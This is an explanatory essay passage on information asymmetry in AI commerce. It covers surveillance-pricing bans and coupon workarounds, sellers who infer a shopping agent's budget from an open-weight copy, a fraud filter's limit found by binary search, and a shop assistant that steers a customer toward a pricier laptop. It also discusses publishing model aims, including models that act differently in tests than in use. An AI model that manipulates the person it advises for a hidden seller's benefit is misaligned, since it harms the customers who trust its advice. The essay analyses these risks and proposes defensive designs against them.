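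| Connecticut | Ban for retailers and delivery services; many other online sellers must disclose the practice | Applies from July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Ban, plus a one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels | Signed in July 2026 |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Council approved it in November 2026 |
| New York State | Ban | Legislature passed it in June 2026; still unsigned in mid-November |

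Sellers might benefit from such a ban too. The shop in an earlier section lost all its customers once they thought it more likely than not that the shop could see what they would pay. It could win them back only with a promise they believed, and a law with fines makes the promise easier to believe. Connecticut's disclosure rule instead requires some online sellers to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", which gives the buyer a reason to look elsewhere.

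Shops may be able to get around these laws with discounts. Suppose one customer would pay $10 and another $6. A shop that normally charges $6 but charges the first customer $10 is doing what the laws forbid. If it instead sets the price at $10 and sends the second customer a $4 coupon, each customer pays the same as before. New York City's bill exempts discounts only if they are legitimate and transparent, and Connecticut's law has detailed exclusions for discounts and loyalty programmes. The effect of the bans will depend partly on whether regulators accept secret, individual coupons as genuine discounts.

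### Whether the knowledge can become a gain

Knowing the other side's payoffs is valuable only to someone who can act on the knowledge, such as by changing a price or choosing a different target. It is less valuable when the other side can deal with someone else. The earlier test, which asks what the informed side would lose by sharing its knowledge, helps separate real conflicts from shared problems. A navigation app loses nothing by telling its user that it knows where they want to go, while a shop might lose a great deal by telling customers the highest price it thinks they would accept.

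When a shopping agent is built on an open-weight model, sellers can study a private copy of it. They don't know the user's budget, but what they learn from the copy can reveal it. For example, if tests show that the agent always opens by offering 60% of its budget, a seller who is offered $48 can work out that the budget is $80.

The operator can make the agent choose the percentage at random between 40% and 80%, so that an offer of $48 is consistent with any budget from $60 to $120. A safer design never gives the model the budget, so the model can't reveal it even to a seller who knows the weights. The agent bases its offers on other shops' prices, and separate payment software refuses any purchase above the budget.

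Competition protects the user as well. If another shop sells the same item for $65 and the agent checks, a seller who knows that the budget is $80 still can't charge more than $65. So this agent does face the asymmetry, but mostly when it buys things that only one seller offers. The operator should run the sellers' tests before the sellers do.

**A fraud filter.** A bank's filter obviously aims to stop fraud without holding up too many honest payments, so fraudsters gain little from confirming its aims. They want to know its rule. Suppose the filter holds every payment above a secret limit of $400, and a fraudster knows only that the limit is below $1,024. Stolen cards cost $20 each, and each works for one attempt. Finding the limit by binary search takes ten cards, which cost $200. Three of the ten payments go through, for $256, $384 and $400, so the fraudster makes an $840 profit while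 learning the limit. Each later card brings in $400.

The bank can draw a new limit for each payment, anywhere between $200 and $600. The fraudster's best plan is then to try $300, which succeeds three quarters of the time and brings in $225 on average. Even a fraudster who knows the odds exactly can't do better. If honest payments are spread evenly over the same range, the filter holds half of them under either rule, so this protection doesn't inconvenience more customers.

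The bank doesn't know the fraudster's costs. If a usable stolen card cost $250, the random limit would make this fraud unprofitable and the fixed one wouldn't. If it cost $20, neither limit would deter the fraud, and the bank would need much lower limits or another check. The bank is the uninformed side here, and it would gain more from finding out what fraudsters pay for cards than from hiding what the filter is for.

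**An assistant that advises the person it sells to.** A shop's assistant may know a customer's budget and fears, while the customer doesn't know what the shop has told the assistant to sell. For example, a customer with $1,000 might ask which of two laptops to buy without knowing whether the shop has told the assistant to favor one.

| | Price | Worth to the customer | Customer's gain | Shop's profit |
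|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic laptop | $700 | $900 | $200 | $40 |
| Premium laptop | $900 | $950 | $50 | $150 |

An assistant that works for the customer recommends the basic laptop, but one that works for the shop can recommend the premium model and dwell on the customer's earlier complaints about slow computers. If the customer takes this advice, the shop earns $110 more and the customer gains $150 less.

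Everyone pays the same price for each laptop, so this would probably fall outside a law like Connecticut's, which defines surveillance pricing as setting a customized price. The assistant instead uses what it knows to change the customer's choice. This is the most worrying of the three cases, because a customer who asks for advice may not realize there is an opponent. Customers can protect themselves by not mentioning their budget and by asking the same question of an assistant that has nothing to sell.

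OpenAI says it intends to optimize its models' responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, and it promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. The promise about hidden instructions covers only OpenAI's own products, so a shop's customers can't rely on it when they use an assistant the shop has built on an OpenAI model.

### Should developers publish an AI's aims?

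The main argument for publishing an assistant's intended behaviour is accountability. OpenAI writes that a public target helps people tell whether a surprising behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice. Without one, a user who got the wrong laptop couldn't show that the assistant had departed from what its developer intended. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, but still considers it important to be open about what Anthropic intends.

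Publishing can also help a system get what it wants from others. In Schelling's example, the house buyer's bet lowered the price only because the seller learned of it. If sellers know that an agent never pays more than the lowest price elsewhere, they have no reason to ask for more. Similarly, the rule against inventing a bereavement costs one traveller the $150 that a lie might have saved, but an airline that trusts the rule could accept an agent's true report of a death without asking for proof.

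These benefits depend on the system behaving as described. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October Spec. A dishonest company could also publish admirable aims and train its models for different ones. Outsiders need ways to check, and OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios for the Spec. Under one of the new rules, according to Mowshowitz, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. A model that learned this would behave more consistently in tests and in use, which could make the tests more informative for auditors but would also help opponents who study the model.

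Developers can publish their models' aims and rules of conduct while giving opponents fairly little advantage, as long as operators protect budgets and detection limits. In the three cases, the most damaging secrets to reveal were a user's budget, a filter's limit and a shop's sales instructions, and a developer doesn't have to include any of these in a general statement of aims. Fraudsters already know what a fraud filter is for. Publishing does help opponents in some ways, because they can learn which lies an agent won't tell and plan their questions accordingly, or look for situations in which two of its values conflict.

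Sales instructions are different because they are hidden from the customer. If a shop pays its assistant's operator more for selling the premium laptop, keeping this secret protects the shop's profit at the customer's expense. Customers can't learn of such an arrangement from the developer's published rules, so the shop or the operator would have to disclose it.
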